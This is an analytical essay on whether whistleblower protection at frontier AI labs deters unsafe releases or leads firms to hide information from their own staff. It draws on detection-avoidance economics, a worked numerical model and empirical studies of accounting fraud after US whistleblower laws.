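# Whistleblower exposure and AI labs: does the prospect of disclosure deter unsafe conduct or make firms more secretive?

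## Whistleblower exposure and the ways a lab can respond

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing or danger in an organisation by someone inside it. Many countries forbid employers to punish people for it, and legislators have recently begun to write such rules for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These rules are meant to let information out, but they may also change what a lab does before anyone discloses anything. A company that knows its staff can report it might run fewer risks, or it might instead limit how many of them know about those risks.

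Suppose a lab plans to release a new model in a week, and its safety team finds that, with a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round a model's safeguards), the model will plan and carry out damaging cyberattacks. Some fifty people have seen the result, and the managers know that any of them could lawfully take it to a regulator. The managers can delay the release and fix the problem, or they can release on schedule, hope that all fifty stay quiet, and let only eight people see the result next time. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) uses a similar hypothetical, in which the company also publicly misrepresents its test results. The scenario is fairly realistic. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* to report that many employees of the two companies no longer believe anyone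 can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some of them fear that executives will choose profit over safety.

### Exposure and protection

Whistleblower exposure is the chance that an insider reveals a firm's conduct to a regulator, the press or the public. Reporting to one's own employer is also whistleblowing, but it does not expose the firm to outsiders. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* lists internal reporting as the first of three levels, below government and the public. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied well-known cases from 1978 to 2020. Half of the whistleblowers first went to someone inside the organisation, and at least 83% eventually went to someone outside it.

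Whistleblower protections are legal rules that bar retaliation against insiders who make certain disclosures. Under the usual remedy, an employee whose employer retaliates can sue or complain to an agency, and may win money or the job back, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal think tank. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that public employees in the United States generally have stronger protection than private ones, and that private companies build most of the large models. Some programmes also offer rewards. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, awards whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide by the law firm Debevoise.

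A firm can face exposure even when the law does not protect whistleblowers. In 57–67% of Beri and Baker's cases, whistleblowers spoke out and suffered retaliation. Protection makes speaking out less risky, so how much it increases exposure depends on how many people would otherwise stay quiet out of fear.

California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, protects staff of frontier developers who report certain catastrophic risks or misleading safety statements (Transformer, *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*). The EU has a general whistleblower directive and provisions in its AI Act. The United States has no federal equivalent. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still a bill in August 2026, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

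Once someone has made a disclosure, it is fairly easy to follow effects such as an investigation, a penalty or a correction. For instance, after restrictive exit contracts became public in 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both dropped non-disparagement terms from their standard agreements, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies.

Effects that occur before any disclosure are much harder to observe, because conduct that a firm gave up for fear of exposure produces no whistleblower, and neither does conduct that it hid well. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people who successfully spoke up. At least two-thirds of the cases involved an organisation that had already had a whistleblower, and at least half involved one that would later have another. These repeat cases do not necessarily show that deterrence failed,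 because most of the organisations had more than 10,000 employees, and some repetition is likely at that size whatever managers have learned.

### Deterrence

Deterrence works when a firm refrains from misconduct because it expects exposure to be likely or damaging. In the example, the managers hold the release because one of the fifty will probably talk. Beri and Baker apply the same logic to international agreements on AI. A country that expects to escape notice may gain by breaking such an agreement while others keep it, and a whistleblower programme makes this less attractive by raising the odds of discovery. Discovery deters only if it has bad consequences for the violator, so Beri and Baker also want sanctions high enough to offset the gains from lawbreaking.

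Short of dropping a project, a firm can look for problems earlier and fix them while they are small. The usual way to hear about them is an internal reporting channel, such as a hotline or a designated officer. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, told Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that companies tend to improve these channels when countries pass whistleblower protection laws, so senior managers learn of trouble sooner. This is plausible, because a firm that fears a report to the regulator has good reason to want to hear about the problem first.

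A company can also use an internal reporting channel to bury complaints. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's channel ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint went further. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, want the channel to be independent of both executives and lawyers, preferably under the board. They also want monthly updates for the person who raised the concern and quarterly reports for officers and directors. Without these features, managers can more easily hold back a report, and the channel may do little more than show them which employees are unhappy.

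### Defensive secrecy

Defensive secrecy is any change in access, records or communication that makes exposure less likely or less damaging while the conduct continues. In the example, the lab still releases the model with weak safeguards, but fewer people could prove it. Most of the methods are common management practices that firms have ordinary reasons to use.

| Method | What it does to exposure | An ordinary reason for the same act |
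|---|---|---|
| Narrower access | Fewer people know enough to report | Keeps model weights and trade secrets from thieves |
| Fewer written records | A whistleblower has less to show, an investigator less to find | Saves time and leaves less for an intruder to copy |
| Oral decisions | Sets one person's memory against another's | Speed |
| Routing work through lawyers | Lets the firm claim attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps confidential legal advice out of evidence, subject to exceptions | The firm needs candid legal advice |
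| Not running studies whose results could hurt | No damaging result exists | Staff, time and computing power are scarce |
| Contracts or dismissals that discourage speech | Makes speaking more expensive | Enforces real duties of confidentiality |

Restricting employees' access to information is probably the most effective way for a lab to reduce its exposure to whistleblowers. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. An engineer who sees only one part of a safety test may never realise there is anything to report, and would struggle to show a reasonable belief in danger, which Ganz and Koch recommend as the standard for protection.

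Contracts, by contrast, keep employees quiet about what they already know. A nondisclosure agreement can have this effect even if no court would enforce it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, that sweeping agreements discourage reporting because employees do not know they are unenforceable. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people stay silent, or stop writing things down, for fear of consequences. A dismissal can have the same effect, whatever the employer's reason for it, because colleagues seldom learn enough to judge that reason. When OpenAI fired three employees in 2026 over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, the remaining staff had to interpret the decision for themselves. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported the firings as a limit on dissent.

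### Telling security from secrecy

Compartmentalisation, or limiting information to those judged to need it, is the hardest of these methods to classify because labs have real secrets to protect. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring someone with access to them. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. Trade secret law gives firms another reason to restrict access, because it protects information only if the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

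Some labs give safety as the reason for restricting information. Conjecture, an AI company, wrote an internal policy that puts each project in its own silo, reasoning that a few large secrets are easier to keep than many small ones. The policy is mainly meant to prevent accidental leaks and leaves protection against spies for later. Although this reasoning doesn't concern whistleblowers, silos still reduce the chance of exposure because fewer people know enough about each project to report it.

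A lab's motives are hard to observe, so an outsider has to look at how it restricts access. Timing is the easiest thing to check. A lab has a security reason to tighten access after an attempted theft or when it starts training a model worth stealing, but less of one the week after a bad test result. Timing alone settles little, because a press leak that embarrasses the lab also reveals a real hole in its security.

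Who lost access is more telling. Thieves can work through anyone, so a security rule should exclude everyone whose job doesn't require the material, including senior managers. If the rule mainly excludes people who have raised objections, while others with no greater need keep their access, security does not explain the pattern. Restrictions on safety staff deserve particular attention. An evaluator can read the results of a cyberattack test without having a copy of the model's weights, so a lab can restrict access to the weights and still share the results. Withholding the results from safety staff makes the lab less able to catch its own mistakes, so a security plan would need a strong reason to do it.

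A lab's records are the best evidence of whether its secrecy is meant to stop spies or whistleblowers. A lab that fears spies can encrypt a test report, log everyone who opens it and keep it for an auditor. It has little security reason to stop writing the report, because the argument that an unwritten report cannot be stolen would justify keeping no records at all.

### The case for protection and the worry about secrecy

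Advocates of whistleblower protection start with what insiders know. Bullock and Arnold, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, argue that the people who helped build a model will often be the only ones able to identify its risks, and that the US government had few other ways to learn of them in 2025. Securities trading is far better understood, yet the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. A protection law also places little burden on companies, which must only refrain from retaliating against people who lawfully report and need not file anything or adopt any safety practice.

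Ganz and Koch, whose guide AIWI published, add that whistleblower protections in other industries expose 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. This is a strong argument for protecting whistleblowers as a way to detect fraud, but the figures don't measure how much fraud the protections deterred or how much they led firms to hide better.

The worry about secrecy comes mostly from economic theory. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by the accounting researchers Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng. In the model, a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it outside the firm. With moderate rewards, the manager tells the worker, who usually fixes the defect. With very large rewards, the worker would rather report it, so the manager says nothing and the defect stays. Zheng's example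 is the blood-testing company Theranos, whose founder kept staff from piecing together how badly the devices worked. The case shows how much harm such secrecy can do, but not that whistleblower rewards caused it.

In Nan's *Whistleblowing and Information System Design*, the manager decides even earlier, when choosing how good a warning system to build. Without whistleblowing, a perfectly informative system maximizes the firm's value. If the reward for whistleblowing is large enough, a biased system may be better for the firm, and the bias is towards good news when the manager already strongly suspects a defect. For a lab, that would mean safety tests that tend to find no problems when managers expect them.

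Banerjee, Hu and Kim (2024), in *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication*, find both responses in the same firm. In their model, a manager can divert company cash and mislead an employee about a project's progress, and the employee can leak what she hears to investors. Stronger incentives to leak make investors pay more attention to leaks. The manager then diverts less, because diversion lowers the share price, but misleads the employee more, because his words may reach the market. The firm can end up worth less if its success depends heavily on employees acting on accurate information, as a research lab's surely does. More informative mandatory public disclosure reduces both the diversion and the misleading in the model.

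All three models concern incentives to report, above all rewards. AI protection laws mostly just bar retaliation, so they may be far from strong enough to make managers more secretive. But the same effect can occur without rewards if managers think reports have become more likely, and protection is meant to make them more likely. Executives also dislike protection because they fear it will make staff unmanageable. *Whistleblowing*, a 2008 article in the *American Political Science Review*, models a version of this problem, in which protecting employees who go over a manager's head can weaken the manager's power to make them work hard.

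Bullock and Arnold count the light burden of whistleblower protection in its favour, but that light burden also leaves labs room to conceal information. A law that only forbids retaliation does not stop a lab from showing the next bad result to eight people instead of fifty, since the lab has punished nobody. The lab is restrained instead by the drawbacks of hiding information from its own staff, which slows work, makes errors harder to catch, damages trust and adds legal risk. Trust may matter more at a frontier lab than at most companies. Curi reports that top researchers are scarce enough to have pushed OpenAI towards supporting regulation it had resisted, and an investor in the company said that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep these researchers.

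## When a firm complies and when it conceals: a worked model

Hiding a bad test result from its own staff has drawbacks for a lab, but exposure may be worse. Scholars of law enforcement call efforts to escape discovery "detection avoidance". They write mostly about fines and prosecutors, but their reasoning applies fairly easily to whistleblowers, because a colleague who might talk raises the chance of discovery much as an investigator does.

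### Paying to avoid detection

In the standard economic theory of law enforcement, which Gary Becker set out in 1968, would-be offenders compare their gain with the penalty multiplied by the chance they will have to pay it. Becker noticed that detective work uses up resources, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the state. A government could therefore deter crime cheaply by catching few offenders and fining them heavily.

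Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, found a flaw in this plan. Offenders can spend money too, to make discovery less likely, and because that spending is wasteful, the highest possible fine isn't necessarily the best one. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, calculates that an offender who faces a $100,000 fine would pay up to $1,000 to cut the chance of detection by one percentage point. If the fine doubles, so does the amount worth paying.

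Sanchirico concludes that a penalty discourages a violation but also encourages those who still commit it to hide it better. Whistleblower protection should have the same two effects, since it makes each person who knows about a violation a bigger risk to the firm. Sanchirico counts such protection among the rules that make cover-ups harder, because anyone who helps hide the evidence knows where it is. That is true of cover-ups that need helpers, but a firm can respond by involving fewer people.

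Concealment also costs a firm more than it appears to. Companies have to push employees to destroy documents, partly because an employee may prefer to keep a few in case they help in bargaining with prosecutors. Rambus, a chip maker, allegedly held a yearly "shred day" and gave its staff burlap sacks and, at least once, pizza, beer and champagne. To the violator, a dollar spent on concealment is the same as a dollar of fines. Sanchirico therefore counts it as part of the penalty for the original offence, which means that concealment weakens deterrence but does not remove it.

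### Firms that would rather not look

A firm can also avoid damaging evidence by not looking for it. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, showed how the law may discourage firms from monitoring their employees, and Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, restated the argument with a small example. US companies are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the company tried hard to prevent them. Suppose that without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities detect each violation with probability 1/5. The company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2 because the company's own findings can reach the government. The company now expects to pay one and a half fines plus the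 cost of monitoring, so it prefers not to monitor, and a larger fine would strengthen that preference.

A lab's safety tests are monitoring in this sense. They help the lab fix some dangers, but an employee can also take each result to a regulator. If whistleblower protection makes employees more willing to do that, and the liability rules stay the same, the lab has less reason to run the tests. Meta's legal review of its own research raises a similar concern.

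Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to make a firm's liability depend on whether it monitored properly. Suppose the fine is twice the cost of good monitoring, and a firm that monitors well pays no fine. The company in the example can then spend one unit on monitoring or expect to lose two in fines, so it will monitor. This works only if courts can recognise good monitoring, which is probably harder for tests of new AI models than for recordings of stockbrokers' phone calls. Unlike in this example, Arlen and Kraakman would still penalise a diligent firm, with a reduced penalty that makes it bear the cost of the harm.

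Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, are more sceptical of such discounts. In their model, misconduct is profitable even after fines, and a discount for having a compliance programme or for self-reporting makes it more profitable, so the firm may do more harm before anyone stops it. Which view is right depends mostly on how high the penalties are to begin with. If a lab's gain from an early release is much larger than any fine, a discount for good testing would reward the lab without delaying the release.

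### The secrecy tax

Julian Assange founded WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents. In a short text of 31 December 2006, which History of Information's *Wikileaks Manifesto* reprints, he argued that leaks frighten the leaders of secretive or unjust organisations into cutting back efficient internal communication. He called the resulting decline in clear thinking and adaptability within the organisation a "secrecy tax". On this view, easy leaking hurts such organisations far more than open and just ones.

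Sanchirico's account of why people keep records supports part of this. Memory is poor, and teams that avoid writing things down forget promises, misunderstand each other and redo work. But he adds that people can't always tell which notes might become evidence, so they write too little even when their work is legitimate. Honest organisations therefore lose some competence too. Assange welcomed the loss of competence because he thought it would help people replace unjust systems. It is less welcome in a frontier lab, where muddled thinking about a dangerous model could harm people outside the company.

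### A worked example

A small model shows how these costs decide between compliance and concealment. It is an illustration, and its numbers describe no real firm. A lab can fix a model's weak safeguards before release, which serves as the baseline and is worth 0, or it can release the model as it is and gain b = 20. If the weakness becomes public, the lab loses L = 100. Each of the n people who know about it discloses it with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 - q)^n, so the chance of exposure is

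p = 1 - (1 - q)^n

Fifty people know at first. The lab can reduce this to ten at a cost of k, which stands for everything it loses by hiding the problem from the other forty. It then has two ways to misbehave:

- Release with fifty people informed: 20 - 100 × [1 - (1 - q)^50]
- Release with ten people informed: 20 - k - 100 × [1 - (1 - q)^10]

Suppose that a new whistleblower protection law triples q from 0.002 to 0.006.

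| | Exposure if 50 know | Net gain if 50 know | Exposure if 10 know | Net gain if 10 know, k = 10 | Net gain if 10 know, k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law (q = 0.002) | 9.5% | 10.5 | 2.0% | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| After the law (q = 0.006) | 26.0% | -6.0 | 5.8% | 4.2 | -0.8 |

Before the law, neither lab hides the problem, because cutting the number of people who know would save 7.5 in expected losses, which is less than either value of k. After the law, a release that fifty people know about loses money. The lab with k = 10 can still earn 4.2 by hiding the problem, so it does. The lab with k = 15 would lose 0.8 by hiding it, so it fixes the safeguards instead.

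Even at k = 10, the law deters some misconduct. Before the law, releasing the model cost the lab 9.5 in expected losses. Now it costs 15.8, which is 10 for hiding the problem plus 5.8 for the remaining risk of exposure. If the early release were worth 15 instead of 20, the lab would have gone ahead before the law but not after it.

Stronger protection would deter the first lab as well. At k = 10, hiding is the lab's best choice only while q is between about 0.0027 and 0.0105. Below that range the lab has no need to hide, and above it even ten people are too many. At k = 15 the range shrinks to between 0.0043 and 0.0051, and once k exceeds about 15.6 the lab never hides. In Nan and Zheng's model of whistleblower rewards, by contrast, the manager conceals the defect when rewards are highest, because he can keep it entirely to himself. Very strong protection is therefore safest where a fair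 number of people must know about the danger for the work to go ahead.

### Penalising concealment

Lawmakers could instead add a penalty for the concealment itself. Suppose the lab with k = 10 must pay an extra 80 if misconduct it hid from its staff comes out. Its expected loss from exposure rises from 5.8 to 10.5, and hiding now loses about 0.5. Since a release that fifty people know about already loses 6.0, the lab fixes the safeguards.

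Sanchirico would expect the lab to disguise its concealment. It could spend 2 on paperwork that presents the restriction as a security measure. If the extra penalty then followed only a quarter of exposures, hiding would earn about 1.0 again. A higher penalty would give the lab a reason to spend more on the paperwork. Sanchirico doesn't want to abolish penalties for concealment, but he would rather make the money spent on concealment less effective. For example, offering leniency for evidence encourages employees to keep secret copies, so destroying documents achieves less.

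In the model, if the lab pays 10 to keep the result among ten people but twenty-five eventually learn of it because colleagues talk, the lab loses about 4.0 by hiding it. Concealment is no longer worthwhile once eighteen people know. Statutory record-keeping duties may have a similar effect, because they leave evidence that the lab can't quietly remove.

### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that each of the fifty employees decides independently whether to disclose. But colleagues share managers and friends, and each may wait for someone else to speak. If all fifty would make the same choice, the chance of exposure would be only q, and the lab would gain nothing by telling fewer people. If their choices are partly linked, the table overstates both the risk of exposure and what the lab gains by hiding.

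Employees also differ in how likely they are to talk. Suppose forty-nine of the fifty would each disclose with probability 0.0015 and one with probability 0.2. The chance of exposure is again about 26%, but the lab can cut it to about 7% by excluding that one person. This is nearly as effective as excluding forty people in the original example, and probably much cheaper. But it is easier to notice, especially if the person has already complained and can argue that the exclusion was retaliation.

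The forty people who lose access may resent it, and the ten who keep it may take the secrecy as a sign of guilt. Either group could become more likely to talk, although the forty might have little to report beyond their exclusion. If the restriction raised q among the ten from 0.006 to more than 0.0105, the firm would no longer gain by hiding at k = 10. A manager who wants to hide something therefore needs a believable reason for the restriction, such as security.

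A disclosure also has to be credible. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016), in *Why can modern governments tax so much?*, model firms that could cheat on tax together with their employees. They find that firms with many employees and accurate business records cannot sustain this cheating, because any one employee can reveal it. Without records, a regulator has only the employee's word. Suppose outsiders would believe an undocumented account only four times in ten. After the law, a lab that kept all fifty people informed and wrote nothing down would earn 9.6, minus whatever it lost by having no records. If that loss were below about 5.4, the lab would do better to stop keeping records than to inform fewer people. The loss could easily be higher, because engineers can hardly reproduce an undocumented test.

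The model also assumes that whoever makes the decision bears the firm's gains and losses. A manager may collect a bonus for an early release and leave before any misconduct is exposed. If managers bore only half of the firm's loss from exposure, releasing the AI model with fifty people informed would still earn them 7.0 after the law. Arlen and Kraakman recommend tying pay to long-run profits, which any eventual penalties would reduce. Arlen (2012) argues in *Corporate Criminal Liability* that deterring corporate crime generally requires penalties for both the firm and the individuals responsible. But shareholders may want the misconduct too. In Admati and colleagues' model, a firm can cancel out a fine on its manager by granting the manager more shares or providing insurance against the fine.

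### Is concealment expensive for a lab?

Safety work gives labs a good reason to share bad news widely internally. One team may find a weakness, another has to reproduce it, and engineers then need the details to fix it and avoid repeating it in the next model. If only ten people know, the others may work from false assumptions about what the model can do.

On the other hand, labs already have compartments for security. Once a lab has put a project in a silo, as Conjecture planned to do with each of its projects, keeping one more secret there takes little extra effort. Managers who have decided not to fix a problem also have less reason to let many people see it, since they no longer need the people who would have fixed it.

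So k probably varies more between secrets than between labs. It should be low for the abilities of an unreleased model that a small team is testing in isolation. A weakness in a widely used product is much harder to hide, because other employees and customers may discover it. Whistleblower protection should therefore work well for released products, but is more likely to lead to concealment around internal models. Giving safety staff access to a lab's security compartments also keeps k higher.

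### Fewer violations or better hiding?

Suppose a hundred labs are like the one with k = 10. All of them release unsafe models both before and after the law, but the number of cases that become public falls from about 9.5 to about 5.8. A researcher who counted public cases would see a fall of nearly 40% and might conclude that the law had worked. A hundred labs with k = 15 would also produce fewer cases, and for them that conclusion would be right.

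The gap between actual and detected violations is large in practice. Admati and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities and others detect only a third of frauds at large public companies. Berger and Lee have to account for the same gap when they estimate accounting fraud after US whistleblower laws. Firms' confessions don't close the gap either. Sanchirico notes that the violations companies reported under a US Environmental Protection Agency self-disclosure programme were disproportionately minor, perhaps because some companies used small confessions to draw attention away from larger violations.

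Other observations could help to separate the two explanations:

| Observation after the law | If firms commit fewer violations | If firms hide them better |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found by random outside inspections | Fall | Stay level or rise |
| Failures that customers or outside testers can see | Fall | Stay level |
| Concerns raised through internal reporting channels | May rise at first, as staff report problems early | Fall, as fewer people know enough to raise them |
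| Number of staff who can read safety results | Stays about the same | Falls, perhaps most among likely objectors |
| Time between a violation and its discovery | Stays about the same or falls | Rises |

Random inspections are the best of these tests, because the sample doesn't depend on whether an insider talks. But if a lab never ran a test, there is no bad result for inspectors to find, though they could test the model themselves. Access logs are easier to check, but the lab controls them, and it might also tighten access after an attempted theft. Time to discovery is the slowest measure, because the best-hidden violations may take years to find.

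## Accounting fraud after US whistleblower laws

The largest body of evidence on whether whistleblower laws deter misconduct comes from the financial statements of US public companies. These companies must publish their statements in a common format, so researchers can look for signs of fraud even in firms that nobody has caught. Most studies find fewer signs of fraud after the laws took effect, although some firms seem to have responded by keeping employees quiet or moving accounting jobs out of easy reach of US regulators.

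### Protection first, rewards later

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. The act forbids public companies to retaliate against employees who report financial fraud, and requires them to run a confidential internal channel for complaints about accounting. Employees who think their employer has retaliated against them can complain to the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). *Whistleblowing Allegations, Audit Fees, and Internal Control Deficiencies* (Kuang, Lee and Qin) cites government figures showing that OSHA dismissed 66% of claims under the act from 2006 to 2016, and that only 20% ended well for the whistleblower.

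The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced SEC rewards for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous, and the SEC pays more to those who first reported inside the company. The SEC received 3,001 tips in 2012 and 3,923 in 2015, according to Lee's (2017) University of Chicago doctoral dissertation, *Does the Threat of Whistleblowing Reduce Accounting Fraud?*

### After an employee complains

Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, studied 317 large public companies whose employees had complained to OSHA of retaliation between 2003 and 2010, before the SEC began rewarding whistleblowers. Wilde compared them with similar companies that had no known complaint. After the complaint, the companies misreported their finances less than the comparison group and became less aggressive about tax. Both effects lasted at least two years beyond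 the year of the complaint. According to Newswise, Wilde's explanation is that a complaint warns managers that the SEC or another regulator may look at them more closely.

These managers already knew that somebody had talked. A whistleblower law is also supposed to restrain managers who don't know whether anybody will, and Wilde's study can't show whether it does. Some of the improvement may also have had causes other than deterrence. The target companies were unusually likely to be misreporting before the complaint, according to *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* by the watchdog group POGO. Unusual behaviour tends to drift back towards the average, and inflated accounts partly reverse over time, because income that a firm books too early is missing from later years. Comparison with the control firms corrects for both effects only if those firms' accounts looked equally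 suspicious at the start.

The sample also excludes whistleblowers who never filed a retaliation claim with OSHA. It therefore leaves out companies that fixed the problem after an employee raised it, and companies that hid their misconduct so well that nobody complained.

### A control group from pension funds

To measure the effect of a general threat, a researcher needs firms that didn't face it. Dodd-Frank left almost no such firms, because it covered all US public companies at nearly the same time. Comparing the years before and after 2011 would mix the effect of its whistleblower rewards with everything else that changed after the financial crisis.

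Berger and Lee avoided this problem in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (*Journal of Accounting Research*, 2022) by using the False Claims Acts, which reward people who expose fraud against a government. The federal act does little about fraud against shareholders because it doesn't directly harm the federal government. But states invest their employees' pensions in shares, so a company that deceives its shareholders may also be defrauding a state. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had acts broad enough to cover this. Another 11 had acts covering only fraud against Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and 22 had none.

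A company's exposure to these laws depended on who owned its shares rather than where it was based. Ohio had no such act, but if a Californian state pension fund bought shares in an Ohio company, an employee there could claim a reward under Californian law for exposing fraud. This gave Berger and Lee two groups of firms:

| | Rewards for reporting accounting fraud, 2008–2010 | Rewards from 2011 |
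|---|---|---|
| A pension fund from a state with a broad act owns shares | State | State and federal |
| No such fund owns shares | None | Federal |

If rewards deter fraud, signs of it should have fallen more after 2011 in the second group, for which the threat was new. Berger and Lee found that the estimated probability of fraud fell by 12 to 22% in that group relative to the first, depending on the statistical model. They also found that it fell by 11.5% when firms first came under a broad state act, and by more where the state offered whistleblowers more money. The sample covered more than 1,800 companies, according to Berger's business school, Chicago Booth.

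Lee's dissertation, an earlier version of this work, estimated the effect of the state acts at 7%, using data on 3,164 firms and 24 pension funds from 2001 to 2010. Its estimate for the SEC programme was 7.3%, well below the later range. The size of the estimated effect depends on the sample and the model, but its direction does not seem to.

The state acts impose no duties on companies, so Lee attributes the whole effect to the threat of whistleblowing. But the effect was not significantly larger at firms in which the pension funds held larger stakes, which fits this explanation poorly because managers are more likely to notice a fund with a large stake and respond to the threat. About 80% of the newly exposed firms became exposed because a fund bought their shares, so the fall might partly reflect the kinds of firms the funds chose to invest in.

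Lee tested this with funds from states whose acts covered only Medicaid fraud. If the funds' choice of shares explained the result, accounts should also have improved at the companies in which these funds bought shares. The estimated improvement there was about half as large and statistically insignificant, but the test had only 372 firms, too few to rule out a modest effect. Better evidence comes from companies whose shares the funds already owned when a state passed its act. Their estimated probability of fraud fell by about 9%, which new share purchases cannot explain.

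### Why honest managers respond too

Berger and Lee argue that the threat of whistleblowing should make managers look for fraud instead of hiding it. An honest manager can't know about every fraud in a large company, and an employee who does know about one may go to the SEC. The SEC and the Department of Justice treat companies more leniently when they report their own problems, so the manager gains by tightening controls and finding the fraud before the employee reports it.

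This reasoning works best for misconduct that starts below the managers, who can hardly restrict access to a fraud they have not yet discovered. When managers commit or approve the misconduct themselves, they know what to hide and from whom. The studies above do not separate the two kinds of fraud, so a fall in the average could reflect better controls over junior staff, with little change in misconduct by managers.

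### What the F-score can detect

All these estimates rely on the F-score, a formula that Patricia Dechow and colleagues developed in 2011 to predict accounting misstatements. It uses figures from a company's published accounts, such as the growth of its receivables (money that customers still owe), its inventory, its return on assets and whether it has recently issued shares or debt. A score of about 1 is normal. Companies that were misstating their accounts averaged 1.9, and the formula correctly identifies about 70% of them, according to Lee. A 7% fall therefore takes an average company's score from about 1.00 to 0.93.

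The formula comes from frauds that the authorities caught, so it is best at recognising frauds that resemble them. Lee accepts this but argues that it does little harm, because whistleblower laws should raise the share of frauds that are detected, so if detected fraud falls anyway, total fraud must have fallen even more. But this assumes that firms don't respond by hiding fraud better. If they do, the share detected could fall, as it does for the lab that conceals its test results in the worked example.

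Lee also split the score into its parts. Receivables and "soft" assets (those other than cash, property and equipment) accounted for about 80% of the fall. Lee reads this as evidence that managers corrected the accounts that companies most often misstate. The same pattern could appear if they moved the fraud elsewhere. A company that invents a sale on credit is left with a receivable that nobody will pay, which raises its score. If the company instead secretly sends money to an accomplice, who returns it as payment for the goods, no receivable remains. This method also requires false explanations for the outgoing money, so it is harder to carry out and involves more people who might talk. Some firms would probably give up the fraud instead, which makes a complete shift unlikely.

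The estimated benefit also depends on how much fraud goes undetected. Berger and Lee combine the midpoint of their range, 17%, with an estimate that 11.2% of large public companies are committing fraud at any time. This implies that the SEC programme prevents fraud at about 1.9% of such companies, or roughly one in fifty. Lee's dissertation uses a much lower fraud rate, 0.37%, from the research behind the F-score. A 17% reduction from that rate would prevent fraud at about one company in 1,600. The larger figure assumes that rewards reduce undetected fraud by the same proportion as fraud the authorities catch, but if companies responded to the rewards by concealing fraud better, more of it would go undetected.

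### Other ways to measure deterrence

Christine Wiedman and Chunmei Zhu reached a similar result without using pension funds. They looked at accruals, the income and expenses that a company records before cash changes hands, and estimated how large these should be for each company. Unusually large accruals suggest aggressive reporting. Abnormal accruals at US companies were about 11% lower after the SEC programme began, according to an early version of the study summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting*. This fall was significantly larger than at Canadian companies. Health care companies, which already faced whistleblower rewards under the federal False Claims Act, showed no significant fall.

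The published version, *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program* (Wiedman and Zhu, 2023), also finds a lower likelihood of fraud after controlling for economic trends and the other parts of Dodd-Frank. Companies with weak internal reporting programmes were more likely to change, as one would expect, because their employees had more reason to go straight to the SEC. Wiedman and Zhu attribute the improvement to better internal programmes and more capable members of audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's accounts. This is among the better evidence that firms under threat of exposure repair their controls. The early version also found that companies reported fewer weaknesses in those controls, but this is harder to interpret because companies could have either fixed the weaknesses or kept quiet about them.

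Data on insider trading provide a check that does not depend on accruals. In *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading*, Raleigh (2023) compared firms where the SEC programme greatly increased the chance of whistleblowing with firms where the increase was smaller. Insiders at the more affected firms made relatively smaller profits on the shares they bought and sold shares less often before bad news. Executives could still tip off friends, whose trades would not appear in this data, but it is encouraging that a different kind of misconduct seems to respond in the same way.

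### Internal hotlines

If firms respond to the threat of disclosure by listening to their employees, their use of internal reporting channels should reflect this. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses data on nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US public companies, obtained from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for them. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer material lawsuits and smaller government fines.

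CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) summarises a draft study from the same year. In the draft, a company that used its hotline one standard deviation more than another (roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. The draft found no sign that heavy hotline use led to more reports to regulators.

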